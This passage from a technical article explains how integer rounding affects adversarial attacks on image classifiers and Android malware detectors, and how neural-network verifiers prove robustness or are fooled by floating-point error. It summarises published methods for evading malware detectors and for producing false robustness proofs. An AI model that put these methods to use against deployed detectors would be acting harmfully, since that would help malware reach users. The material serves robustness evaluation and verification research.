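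- Allowing larger changes helped DBA but not L-BFGS, DeepFool or DeepXplore.
- Demanding a more confident wrong answer, as κ does, helped C&W but not ZOO.

Even the three tools that improved needed larger changes or more queries, and none of the nine got rid of its rounding errors entirely.

These figures can't be used to rank the tools, because the networks, data and distances differ from row to row, which Bu and colleagues say makes comparisons unfair. The Planet result also rests on only 20 images. In a targeted attack, a rounded image also counts as a failure if the network gives a wrong class other than the chosen one. In a later test of the L-infinity version of C&W on ImageNet, the gap was 76% for targeted attacks and 32% for untargeted ones. The figures also reflect old software and defaults, since the preprint with the same table dates from 2019.

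More recent measurements suggest that rounding has become less of a problem for attacks with a fixed radius but remains one for attacks that seek the nearest adversarial example. In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested seven gradient attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. After rounding to the nearest integer, PGD against Inception-v3 kept 96% of its successes, BIM with a step of 0.01 (2.55 levels) kept 86%, and C&W kept 25%. The BIM result shows that BIM was immune to rounding in the earlier study because its steps were whole levels. When the researchers used images made on one network to attack another, the choice of rounding rule changed the success rate by about one percentage point on average.

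### Repairing an attack and what each repair costs

Using whole-level steps from the start avoids rounding errors without extra computation. However, steps cannot be smaller than one level, which is coarse when the attack radius is only one or two levels, and the method does not suit L2 attacks.

A tester can also round during the attack by keeping the real-valued image for the gradient steps and testing a rounded copy on the complete classifier after each step. The attack then stops only when a rounded copy fools the classifier. This takes one extra run of the network per step, and the attack may pass over many real-valued successes before it finds one that survives rounding. Rounding the real-valued image itself after every step is a mistake when the steps are small, because a step of 0.4 levels from an integer value rounds back to where it started and the attack never moves.

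Rounding by the sign of the gradient moves each fractional value up or down, whichever increases the network's error, instead of to the nearest integer. Bu and colleagues describe it as a small extra FGSM attack after the main one. It raised the success rate after rounding from 10% to 82% for C&W, from 77% to 97% for L-BFGS, from 23% to 36% for DeepFool and from 28% to 37% for DeepXplore. The average squared change per pixel grew by a factor of 1.9.

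Zhu and colleagues call the same rule "adversarial integerization" and add a second stage for images that still fail. In that stage the program estimates how much each pixel would matter if it rose by one level, using integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path between two images. It raises the 20% of pixels with the best estimates by one level, then does the same for lowering. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded on ImageNet after each kind of rounding:

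| Network and attack | Always down | Nearest | Always up | Gradient sign | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, C&W | 82% | 25% | 81% | 96% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, C&W | 79% | 27% | 79% | 97% | 98% |
| VGG16, C&W | 75% | 34% | 74% | 93% | 95% |
| Inception-v3, PGD | 96% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Always rounding down beats nearest rounding by so much because it enlarges about half of the small changes, whereas nearest rounding erases them all. If the stored value is 100 and the attack lowers it to 99.9, rounding down gives 99, a change ten times larger than the attack made. If the attack raises it to 100.1, rounding down gives 100 and the change disappears. Gradient-sign rounding also enlarges changes, but in useful directions. Part of its success comes from making a bigger change, so a fair comparison would also report the distance after rounding.

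Rounding can also push an image outside the radius if the radius is not a whole number of levels, like the 0.3 that Zhu and colleagues used. Their printed algorithms keep values between 0 and 255 but do not clip them to the radius again. A tester who adopts the method should start with a whole-level radius and clip to it again after rounding.

The greedy search by Carlini and Wagner uses more computation to keep the change small. It rounds to the nearest integers. If the attack no longer works, it changes one pixel value at a time, keeping every value an integer, until the network gives the wrong class again. They report that this never failed for their attacks. Bu and colleagues tested it on 200 MNIST digits, where plain C&W lost 12% of its untargeted successes and 25% of its targeted ones to rounding. With the greedy search it lost none, and the changes were no larger. The code they obtained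 from Carlini handled only MNIST, so they have no figure for ImageNet, where rounding hurts attacks most. The search needs the network's gradient repeatedly, which makes it hard to add to a black-box attack.

The repairs give different results on the two-pixel image. DeepFool stops just beyond 49.725 and 202.725, at a distance of 1.80 levels. Gradient-sign rounding gives 49 and 202, which fools the network at a distance of 2.83 levels. The greedy search starts from 50 and 203 and lowers one pixel to reach 49 and 203, which fools the network at 2.24 levels, the smallest distance possible for an integer image that does so.

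*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats rounding as an optimisation problem. It chooses each pixel's final integer change from a short list centred on the change the attack made. With two options per pixel, these are the integers just below and just above that change. A loss compares the probabilities of the original and attacked classes, and is negative when the image fools the network. The optimisation can then balance this loss against the size of the change. Longer lists offer more chances to find a small change that fools the network, but they also make the search larger.

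Since rounding stops so many attacks, a defender might round more coarsely, such as by reducing each pixel to a few shades before classifying the image. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) studied this defence in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. It works well on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but strong white-box attacks break it on ImageNet. Their theoretical analysis suggests that it will fail on all but the simplest datasets. This is consistent with the remedies above, in which an attacker who knows the rounding rule plans for it.

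### Searching the integers without a gradient

A black-box attacker cannot easily use gradient-sign rounding. Estimating the gradient of one 299 × 299 colour image by slightly changing each value in turn takes about 500,000 queries, according to Bu and colleagues. Their alternative, DFA (derivative-free attack), works only with integer pixel values. It needs only the class probabilities for each image it submits and does not need to know the normaliser.

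DFA gives each candidate image a score that measures how far it is from success. In an untargeted attack, the score is 0 if the network gives a wrong class, and otherwise 1 minus the probability of the second most likely class. In a targeted attack, it is 0 if the network gives the target class, and otherwise 1 minus that class's probability. The search for a low score then goes as follows, with the settings they used:

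1. Draw five random changes, each a list of whole numbers between −ε and ε, add them to the image, and query the classifier for their scores.
2. Call the two best changes "good" and the other three "bad".
3. Pick one of the good changes at random, and pick a few coordinates at random (10 for ImageNet, 2 for MNIST).
4. At each of those coordinates, check whether most of the bad changes lie above or below the good one, and narrow the allowed range on that side.
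5. Copy the good change and redraw the chosen coordinates from their narrowed ranges.
6. Restore the full ranges and repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are three new changes. Query their scores, keep the best five of the eight changes, and return to step 2.

Suppose the good change has the value 3 at some coordinate, the three bad ones have 7, 9 and −2, and ε is 10. Two of the three bad values are above 3, so the program picks a random upper limit between 3 and 7, say 5, and draws the new value from −10 to 5. Comparisons between scores steer the search away from bad regions, so it doesn't need a useful gradient from the network. On ImageNet, DFA searches for a 100 × 100 pattern and enlarges it to the size of the photograph, which reduces the number of queries.

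The tests used 200 MNIST digits with a radius of 64 levels and the 100 ImageNet images with a radius of 10. DFA succeeded on every digit in both kinds of attack. Against Inception-v3 the results after rounding were:

| Attack | Untargeted success | Average queries | Targeted success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | 99% | 4,746 | 96% | 12,740 |
| GenAttack | 93% | 4,008 | 84% | 12,369 |
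| NES-PGD | 77% | 4,741 | 47% | 13,421 |
| AutoZOOM | 57% | 2,224 | 43% | 14,322 |
| ZOO | 5% | 85,368 | 5% | 203,683 |

The query counts slightly favour the other tools, because those tools stop at the first real-valued success, which may not survive rounding. ZOO and AutoZOOM, which work with L2 distance, also had a looser limit. Bu and colleagues gave them a radius of 20, while DFA's untargeted changes averaged 8.33. DFA also fooled HGD, a defended classifier, on all 100 images at a radius of 32 levels. HGD cleans images before classifying them and had won the defence track of a 2017 competition.

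White-box BIM did as well as DFA in the same tests, with 100% untargeted and 99% targeted success after rounding. A tester who can compute gradients and is working under an L-infinity limit therefore has little reason to use DFA. DFA is useful when the tester can only query the classifier, or when some step in the classifier has no gradient.

### Features that can only be 0 or 1

Rounding matters most when an input has only two possible values. A common method of detecting Android malware describes an app by a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The smallest possible change is therefore the entire range, so an attack that raises a feature from 0 to 0.4 has no effect after rounding to the nearest value.

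Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, compared three rules for turning real-valued attacks into binary ones. Deterministic rounding turns values of 0.5 and above into 1 and the rest into 0. Randomised rounding turns 0.7 into 1 with 70% probability. Their own rule, prioritised rounding, sorts the features by how much the attack changed them and flips them one at a time, starting with the largest change. It queries the detector once after each flip and stops when the detector calls the app benign. They say the rule also accounts for each feature's importance, but their printed algorithm sorts only by the size of the change.

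They tested the rules on apps with 10,000 features each, using two attacks and four detectors. σ-zero tries to change as few features as possible, and C&W minimises the L2 distance. The table gives the share of malicious apps that evaded detection with prioritised rounding and with the better of the other two rules:

| Detector | σ-zero, prioritised | σ-zero, next best | C&W, prioritised | C&W, next best |
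|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 100% | 94.88% | 100% | 49.45% |
| AT-rFGSM | 85.95% | 78.64% | 68.36% | 26.10% |
| AT-MaxMA | 92.56% | 81.31% | 65.37% | 37.18% |
| PAD-SMA | 79.64% | 69.91% | 36.82% | 8.25% |

The last three detectors had adversarial examples in their training data. The choice of rounding rule matters far more for C&W than for σ-zero because C&W makes many small fractional changes, as it does on large photographs, while σ-zero makes a few large changes that survive almost any rule.

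A weak rounding rule can make a detector look much safer than it is. In an earlier evaluation, PAD-SMA kept an accuracy above 83.45% against 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the number of changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi then built an attack, σ-binary, that applies prioritised rounding inside the loop. After each gradient step, it rounds a copy of the real-valued point and keeps the copy if it evades detection with fewer flipped features than the best one so far. The next step continues from the unrounded point. So that gradient steps can reduce the number of flipped features, the attack replaces the count with a smooth sum of δ²/(δ² + σ) over the features, where δ is the change to a feature. Each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a clearly changed one. Once the search has converged, the attack varies how confident the wrong answer must be, so that it explores both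 sides of the boundary for a binary point that evades detection.

Against PAD-SMA, σ-binary succeeded on 36.34% of malicious apps with fewer than 10 changed features, 89.79% with up to 50, and 94.56% with no limit. These rates count successful lists of features, and an attacker still has to build a working app that matches each list. The study relies on an approximate mapping from earlier work for that step, so some of the lists may not correspond to any app that runs.

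## Proving robustness over a continuous box and over the integer grid

An attack that finds nothing leaves the claim undecided, and settling it takes a verifier. The one-pixel network from the second section is small enough to follow a verifier's steps by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 201) + ReLU(201 − 2x) − 0.5

As before, the original pixel is 100, the radius is one level, and the network is correct when *f* is positive. The robustness claim holds on the three storable values, 99, 100 and 101, but fails on the continuous box from 99 to 101, because *f* falls to −0.5 at 100.5. A second claim, that *f* stays below 3, holds on the whole box, because the largest value of *f* there is 2.5, at 99.

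### Bounding the output

Interval propagation follows the whole box through the network one layer at a time and keeps only the smallest and largest value that each number can take. In the one-pixel network it works like this:

1. The pixel lies between 99 and 101.
2. The input of unit 1, 2*x* − 201, lies between −3 and 1, and the input of unit 2, 201 − 2*x*, lies between −1 and 3.
3. After the ReLUs, unit 1 lies between 0 and 1 and unit 2 between 0 and 3.
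4. So *f* lies between −0.5 and 3.5.

The upper bound is too high to prove that *f* stays below 3. Unit 1 reaches 1 only at *x* = 101 and unit 2 reaches 3 only at *x* = 99, but interval propagation treats the units as independent even though both depend on the same pixel.

The method is still useful because it takes little more computation than running the network twice. On the two-pixel network from the first section, a radius of one level puts the pixels between 50 and 52 and between 203 and 205. Unit 1 is then at least 0.492 and unit 2 stays at zero. The margin, *z*₁ − 2*z*₂ − 0.49, is therefore at least 0.002. This proves the image robust at a radius where the Lipschitz check failed. The proof depends on bounding the margin directly. Separate bounds on the scores would allow class A to fall to 0.984 and class B to rise to 0.998, so they would not prove robustness.

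Linear bound propagation remembers more. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines and carries the lines back to the input. If a unit's input *a* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

α·a ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1

The upper lines for the two units are (*a*₁ + 3)/4 and 3(*a*₂ + 1)/4. Replacing *a*₁ and *a*₂ by their formulas in *x* gives *f*(*x*) ≤ 101.5 − *x*. On the box this bound is at most 2.5, which is the exact maximum of *f*, and this proves that *f* stays below 3.

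With slopes α₁ and α₂, the lower bound is (α₁ − α₂)(2*x* − 201) − 0.5. Equal slopes give −0.5, which is exact, while α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 give −3.5. Modern verifiers therefore search for good slopes by gradient ascent.

Neither kind of propagation is complete. Suppose a network subtracts an identical copy of unit 1 from unit 1. The output is always 0, but the lines let the two copies take different values at the same input, and the best linear upper bound is 0.75. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured this looseness on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Under the L-infinity distance, the largest radius that the incomplete verifiers could certify was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. They note that an incomplete verifier does poorly on networks that were not trained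 to be verified by it.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound tightens loose bounds by splitting the problem into cases. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the claim holds for that case. If not, the verifier picks a ReLU and splits the case in two, one where the unit's input is zero or more and one where it is negative, then bounds each the same way. The verifier has proved the claim once every remaining case has a positive bound. If it has fixed every ReLU in some case and the bound is still negative, the claim is false.

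Even interval bounds can then prove that *f* stays below 3:

- If unit 1 is active, *x* is at least 100.5, unit 2 is zero, and *f* is at most 0.5.
- If unit 1 is inactive, *x* is below 100.5, unit 2 is at most 3, and *f* is at most 2.5.

For the robustness claim, the active case contains the violation at 100.5, and the verifier returns that input.

Once every ReLU in a case has a fixed state, a linear program gives the exact minimum, as in Sälzer and Lange's proof. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic. The number of cases can grow exponentially, but only with the number of ReLUs that change state inside the box.

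Ren and colleagues ran alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading verifier of this type, on 500 robustness questions with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It proved 364 and found counterexamples for 7, leaving 129 unresolved. Network size alone did not determine difficulty, since the verifier settled 53 of 100 questions on a digit classifier with 1,024 ReLUs and 71 of 100 on a photograph classifier with 6,244.

They also ran Oliva, a tool that looks for counterexamples first when it searches the same tree of cases. It found 44 counterexamples, so alpha-beta-CROWN had left at least 37 false claims unresolved. But Oliva proved only 284 claims.

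Their own improvement skips cases by estimating how many splits a case will need, making them all at once, and backtracking if it went too far. It relies on the lower bound rising with every split, which usually happens, but alpha-beta-CROWN chooses new slopes after each split and occasionally ends up with a worse bound. The improvement cut the average time by 17% to 29% and settled 385 of the 500 questions.

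A verifier can also split the input box. Halving the range of each of 3,072 pixels once would create more boxes than any computer could check, so this works only when a network has few inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. Its developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks given enough time, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

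### The network as an integer program

A mixed-integer linear program asks for the smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. Efficient commercial solvers exist for such problems. Tjeng and colleagues translate each ReLU into one extra variable *d*, which is 0 or 1, and four constraints. For a unit with input *a* between *l* and *u* and output *z*:

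- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ a
- z ≤ u·d
- z ≤ a − l·(1 − d)

If *d* = 1, the second and fourth constraints force *z* to equal *a*. If *d* = 0, the first and third force *z* to be 0. For unit 1 of the one-pixel network, where *l* = −3 and *u* = 1, the third and fourth constraints become *z*₁ ≤ *d*₁ and *z*₁ ≤ 2*x* − 201 + 3(1 − *d*₁). The constraints for unit 2 take the same form, with *l* = −1 and *u* = 3. The solver then minimises *z*₁ + *z*₂ − 0.5 over all *x* from 99 to 101. It finds a minimum of −0.5 at *x* = 100.5, which violates the claim.

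The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets each *d* be any fraction between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program, and then splits on *d* variables that take fractional values in the solution. In the linear program, the four constraints reduce to the tightest upper line from the previous method together with *z* ≥ 0 and *z* ≥ *a*. That line depends on *l* and *u*, so tight bounds matter a great deal. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares this encoding with an older one that replaces both −*l* and *u* with the larger of the two, which is 3 for unit 1. At *x* = 100.5, where the true output is 0, the older encoding lets *z*₁ rise to 1.5 instead of 0.75.

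This loss accumulates from layer to layer, though it looks minor for one unit. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on solve time for a digit classifier by removing one optimisation at a time. Their full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and for at least half of the images the solver never split. It took 4,598 seconds with the single-number encoding, and 58 seconds when they computed the bounds for all possible images instead of only those near the given one.

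A unit needs no *d* variable if its bounds show that it is always active or always inactive inside the box. The number of remaining units, called unstable, predicts the solving time far better than the size of the network. These are averages per image on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained with provable bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
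| Same design, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, trained with provable bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |

To find the bounds cheaply, their program starts with interval propagation and solves linear programs only for units whose sign is still in doubt.

This encoding is complete in exact arithmetic, so it can decide cases where attacks find no adversarial example and looser proofs cannot rule one out. For the first network in the table, the attack PGD had found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the test digits, counting digits the network already got wrong, and the best earlier proof gave an upper bound of 5.82%. Tjeng and colleagues determined that the share was exactly 4.38% over the continuous box. A radius of 0.1 is 25.5 pixel levels, but pixels in a stored image change by whole levels, so each can change by at most 25. The share for stored images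 is therefore at most 4.38% and may be lower.

Their largest network had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small photographs. At a radius of 8/255, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of them. However, the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered photographs, which shows how much accuracy a network could lose at the time when it was trained to be easy to verify.

### Restricting the proof to stored inputs

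The easiest change is to shrink the box by rounding its radius down to a whole number of levels (see the second section), which works with any verifier. On the two-pixel image, a complete verifier reports a violation at a radius of 1.5 levels, but interval propagation proves the claim once the radius is rounded down to one level.

Shrinking the box is enough whenever the margin is linear inside it, because a linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, and every corner of the shrunken box is a storable image. Restricting the inputs further can therefore change the answer only if at least one ReLU switches inside the box. This argument does not apply to L2 limits, because a ball has no corners and its worst point is usually not storable.

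In the one-pixel network, both units switch inside the box. The box's limits, 99 and 101, are already whole levels, so shrinking the box to whole levels leaves it unchanged, and the verifier still reports a violation at 100.5.

**Splitting at whole levels.** No stored value lies between 100 and 101, so the user can replace the box with two smaller ones, the interval from 99 to 100 and the single point 101. On the first, unit 1 is always inactive and *f* = 200.5 − 2*x*, which is at least 0.5. At 101, *f* is also 0.5. Interval propagation now proves the claim without a special solver. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's question format allows an input condition made of several boxes, so a user can put both boxes into one question.

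In the integer program, the user adds the constraint that *x* is a whole number. The solver first finds −0.5 at 100.5, as before. Because 100.5 is not a whole number, the solver splits the range into *x* ≤ 100 and *x* ≥ 101 and finds a minimum of 0.5 on both sides, so the answer changes from "violated" to "proved". For pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, the user writes each pixel as *y*/255 and constrains *y* to be a whole number.

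Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, use this device throughout. The weights in their networks are −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit outputs only whether its sum is negative. With stored inputs, the weighted sum of the pixels moves in steps of one level, so the constraints can leave a gap between the largest sum that turns the unit off and the smallest that turns it on. The solver then never has to classify a sum that is almost exactly on the threshold. The one-pixel network has a similar gap, because 2*x* − 201 is odd for any whole number *x* and so never falls between −1 and 1, where the violation lies.

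Restricting inputs to integers helps most when a network has few inputs and the counterexamples lie in slivers narrower than the gap between adjacent levels. With many inputs, a sliver usually contains integer points. Ten pixels that can each take 17 values have about 2 trillion combinations, and if their weights differ, the weighted sums lie very close together. The integer constraint then rarely changes the answer, but it may force the solver to search for one combination of values across thousands of pixels, in a problem that unstable ReLUs have already made hard. If the verifier can prove the claim over the continuous box, the constraint is unnecessary.

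There appears to be no published comparison of solving times with and without integer inputs, so these expectations rest on how the solvers work. It is reasonable to shrink the box and run an ordinary verifier first. If it returns a counterexample, the tester can round it and search the nearby integers, as in the previous section. Declaring the inputs integers is worthwhile only if this finds no integer counterexample. Rounding will probably fail often if the verifier looks for the nearest adversarial example, as MIPVerify (Tjeng and colleagues) can do. That may be why none of the 42 counterexamples that Bu and colleagues obtained from MIPVerify survived rounding.

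When a network has only a few possible inputs, checking them all can work better than any solver. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) applies this method to the networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The developers had trained these networks to imitate a large table, so Jia and Rinard added a layer that rounds every input to the nearest entry in the table, which leaves 860,672 possible inputs.

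They compared enumeration with ReluVal, a verifier that splits the input box, on a property that usually takes verifiers the longest:

| Method | Network with 250 hidden units | Network with 700 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, continuous inputs | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| The 60 table entries inside the property's range | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| All 860,672 table entries | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

Evaluating every entry once is enough to check any number of properties. The check also covers rounding errors in the network's arithmetic if it runs on the software and hardware that the aircraft will use. But the comparison is between two different systems, a network with a rounding layer and one without. The enumeration doesn't cover the network without the layer, because the aircraft would feed it readings that were never tried. The layer can make the advice jump when a reading crosses the midpoint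 between two entries, though Jia and Rinard point to earlier simulations in which this kind of rounding still gave effective advice.

A full check must also include the table entries just outside the property's range that allowed readings can round to. The property limits one angle to between −0.4 and −0.14 radians, and the table's entries are 0.157 apart, so a reading of −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which is outside the range. The 60 entries all lie inside it. Jia and Rinard's formal definition includes the outside entries, and testing them would take almost no extra time.

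### From grid points back to the box

The opposite question is whether tests at grid points can prove something about the points between them. DLV, a verifier that Huang and colleagues published in 2017, searches a finite set of altered inputs, as do SafeCV and the game-based search of Wu and colleagues. Tjeng and colleagues class DLV as an incomplete verifier that discretises the search space, whereas Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, list it among the tools built on SMT solvers, which look for values that satisfy a logical formula. They note that DLV divides the problem into smaller formulas.

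Whatever the search method, a proof for the continuous box needs a limit on how fast the margin can change. Let *L* be a Lipschitz constant, so that the margin changes by at most *L* per unit of distance anywhere in the box. Assign every point of the box to its nearest grid point, and let *r* be the largest distance from any point to its grid point. The box is robust if

margin at g > L · r, for every grid point g

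This follows because the margin at any point of the box is at least the margin at its grid point minus *L*·*r*.

In the one-pixel network, *L* is 2, and *r* is 0.5 for a grid of whole levels, so every grid point needs a margin above 1. The margins are 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the test fails. It fails correctly, because the claim is false on this box.

If the original pixel is 99, the box runs from 98 to 100. The margin is at least 0.5 throughout the box, so the claim is true, but the test fails again because the margin at 100 is only 0.5. A grid with a spacing of a quarter of a level reduces *r* to 0.125 and the required margin to 0.25. All nine grid points pass, which proves the claim for the continuous box. A fine enough grid can always prove the claim if the smallest margin is above zero, but the number of points needed grows as that margin shrinks.

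The condition gets harder to meet as inputs are added. On the two-pixel image at a radius of one level, a point can lie 0.71 levels from the nearest stored image. The margin changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, so every stored image needs a margin of at least 0.0039. The lowest margin is 0.0022, so the test fails, even though interval propagation proves the box robust. On a photograph with 3,072 values, the farthest point is almost 28 levels from the nearest stored image, and the grid is far too large to enumerate. Grid tests are therefore practical only when few inputs can change.

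The constant must also be a true upper bound. An estimate of *L* from the steepest slope at sampled points is too low whenever the sample misses the steepest point, and the result is then not a proof. If the claim covers only stored inputs and the search tries all of them, the proof needs no Lipschitz constant.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The annual verifier competition, VNN-COMP, offers the best comparison of current tools. Its 2026 edition ranked 13 of them on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, with time limits such as 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier and 100 seconds for larger image networks. The leading three were:

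| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% |

Alpha-beta-CROWN also settled all 245 questions in a second track. It had won in 2025 too, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools. It combines linear bound propagation on graphics chips with branch and bound, and for smaller networks it can use the integer program of Tjeng and colleagues. Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, combines many of the same techniques. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. The organisers rejected one of alpha-beta-CROWN's answers and none from the other two tools.

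The entry SuperSimple shows how much the splitting adds. It only runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds, and it settled 46% of the questions. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the leaders, but only 544 proofs.

Results varied widely between sets of questions:

| Questions | Parameters in each network | Inputs | Questions asked | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
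| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet photographs, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |
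| ImageNet photographs, VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 |

VGG16 was the largest network but not the hardest to verify, partly because some of its questions let only one pixel change, which leaves few ReLUs unstable. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain nonlinear functions besides ReLU. On the traffic sign networks, the tools found counterexamples but proved no claims. These networks replace ReLU with a function that outputs only −1 or 1, and a tiny change in the input can flip the output.

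These shares don't apply to a typical network. The organisers of several sets removed questions that a quick bound could prove, and the ImageNet set has 18 questions. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, although it finished tenth overall. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The designers of the transformer set removed nearly all images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

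Nearly all the image questions concern continuous boxes. None of the published descriptions mentions integer inputs, though they don't cover every set. For example, MalBeWare concerns malware detection, where inputs may well be discrete, but the published report gives only its size and network type. Users could declare integer inputs, because every set in the main track also came in Roy and colleagues' VNN-LIB 2.0 format.

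The benchmark closest to having discrete inputs is SAT ReLU, whose 100 networks encode logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Each input ranges over the continuous interval from 0 to 1, and a second output forces it to be exactly 0 or 1, as in Sälzer and Lange's proof. Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and two other tools settled all 100 questions, and PyRAT settled 89. SobolBox, which only samples the network, has a mode that rounds its samples to 0 or 1. This mode found solutions to 49 of the 50 solvable puzzles, but it cannot prove that a puzzle has no solution.

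The same technique could restrict pixels to whole levels, but it scales badly. At a radius of 8 levels, the second output would have to be zero at 17 values of each pixel and positive in between. For each pixel, its graph would have 31 bends inside the box, and each bend needs a ReLU that switches there. For a photograph with 3,072 values, that adds about 95,000 unstable ReLUs, whereas the networks that Tjeng and colleagues timed had a few hundred.

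The safeNLP questions also replace a discrete set with a continuous one. Each input is 30 numbers that represent a sentence, and each box is the smallest one that contains a sentence's reworded versions. A proof covers every point in the box, including the many that don't represent any sentence.

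## Rounding error in floating-point networks and in verifiers

The proofs in the previous section concern networks that compute in exact real arithmetic, but networks usually run in float32, and verifiers generally use floating point too. Rounding error can therefore cause a verifier to "prove" a false claim about the exact network. Even when the verifier is right about the exact network, the network may give a different answer when it runs in float32.

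The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from the first section, which is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64, shows both. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, float32 can represent only even whole numbers, so the computer rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216.

If a network computes this sum and its answer is correct only when the result is above 0.5, a float64 verifier gets 1 and approves the network, but the network gets 0 when it runs in float32 and gives the wrong answer. If the result must instead be below 0.5, a float32 verifier gets 0 and approves the network, although the exact result is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 even in float32.

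Most sums in a network are less extreme. Float32 rounding changes each result by at most one part in about 17 million. This matters only if the margin is tiny or if the network contains large numbers that cancel. Researchers have used both situations to produce false proofs.

### Images just inside the proven region

A complete verifier certifies every input for which the claim is true, even when the smallest margin in the box is barely above zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false proofs at inputs with these tiny margins. They used MIPVerify, whose solver calculates in float64, on two small convolutional networks that run in float32. They used an L-infinity radius of 0.1 for the network that classified handwritten digits and 2/255 for the one that classified CIFAR-10 photographs.

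Their method rests on two observations. The first is that tiny changes to the input produce erratic changes in the computed output. When they changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, too little to switch any ReLU, the exact output would have changed linearly, but the computed scores jumped up and down. The second is that different programs for the same layer produce different rounding errors. PyTorch, the library they used, offers several ways to compute a convolution (a layer that applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image), and the results differ in their last digits.

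The search for a false proof had three steps:

1. Take a test image that MIPVerify proves robust, and dim it until dimming it by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the input in the box around the dimmed image where the margin is lowest.
3. Change small patches of that input at random by up to 0.0000002, staying inside the box, and keep each change that lowers the margin as the running network computes it. Stop after 1,000 rounds.

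They tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five implementations of the convolution. The table shows how many of the 32 proofs they refuted:

| Implementation | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication on a CPU | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch's default on a CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication on a GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Standard convolution on a GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd convolution on a GPU | 7 | 25 |

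The Winograd method is faster than the others but makes larger rounding errors, which fits the higher number of proofs refuted with it. Across all methods, the search refuted 82 of 320 proofs. Most failures came from solver timeouts, or from cases where the network and the verifier disagreed by too much for the search to start near the boundary. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting margin was below 0.00000083, and in 18 of them the network already misclassified the input that MIPVerify returned.

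Dimming an image produces pixel values that an image file cannot store, so the false proofs concern continuous boxes around unusual starting points. They don't show that the network misclassifies any stored image near an ordinary photograph.

It is harder to get false proofs from looser verifiers this way, because they fail to prove robustness close to the boundary. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust and none of the dimmed ones. But when Jia and Rinard also chose the network's weights, they obtained false proofs from CROWN for all five implementations.

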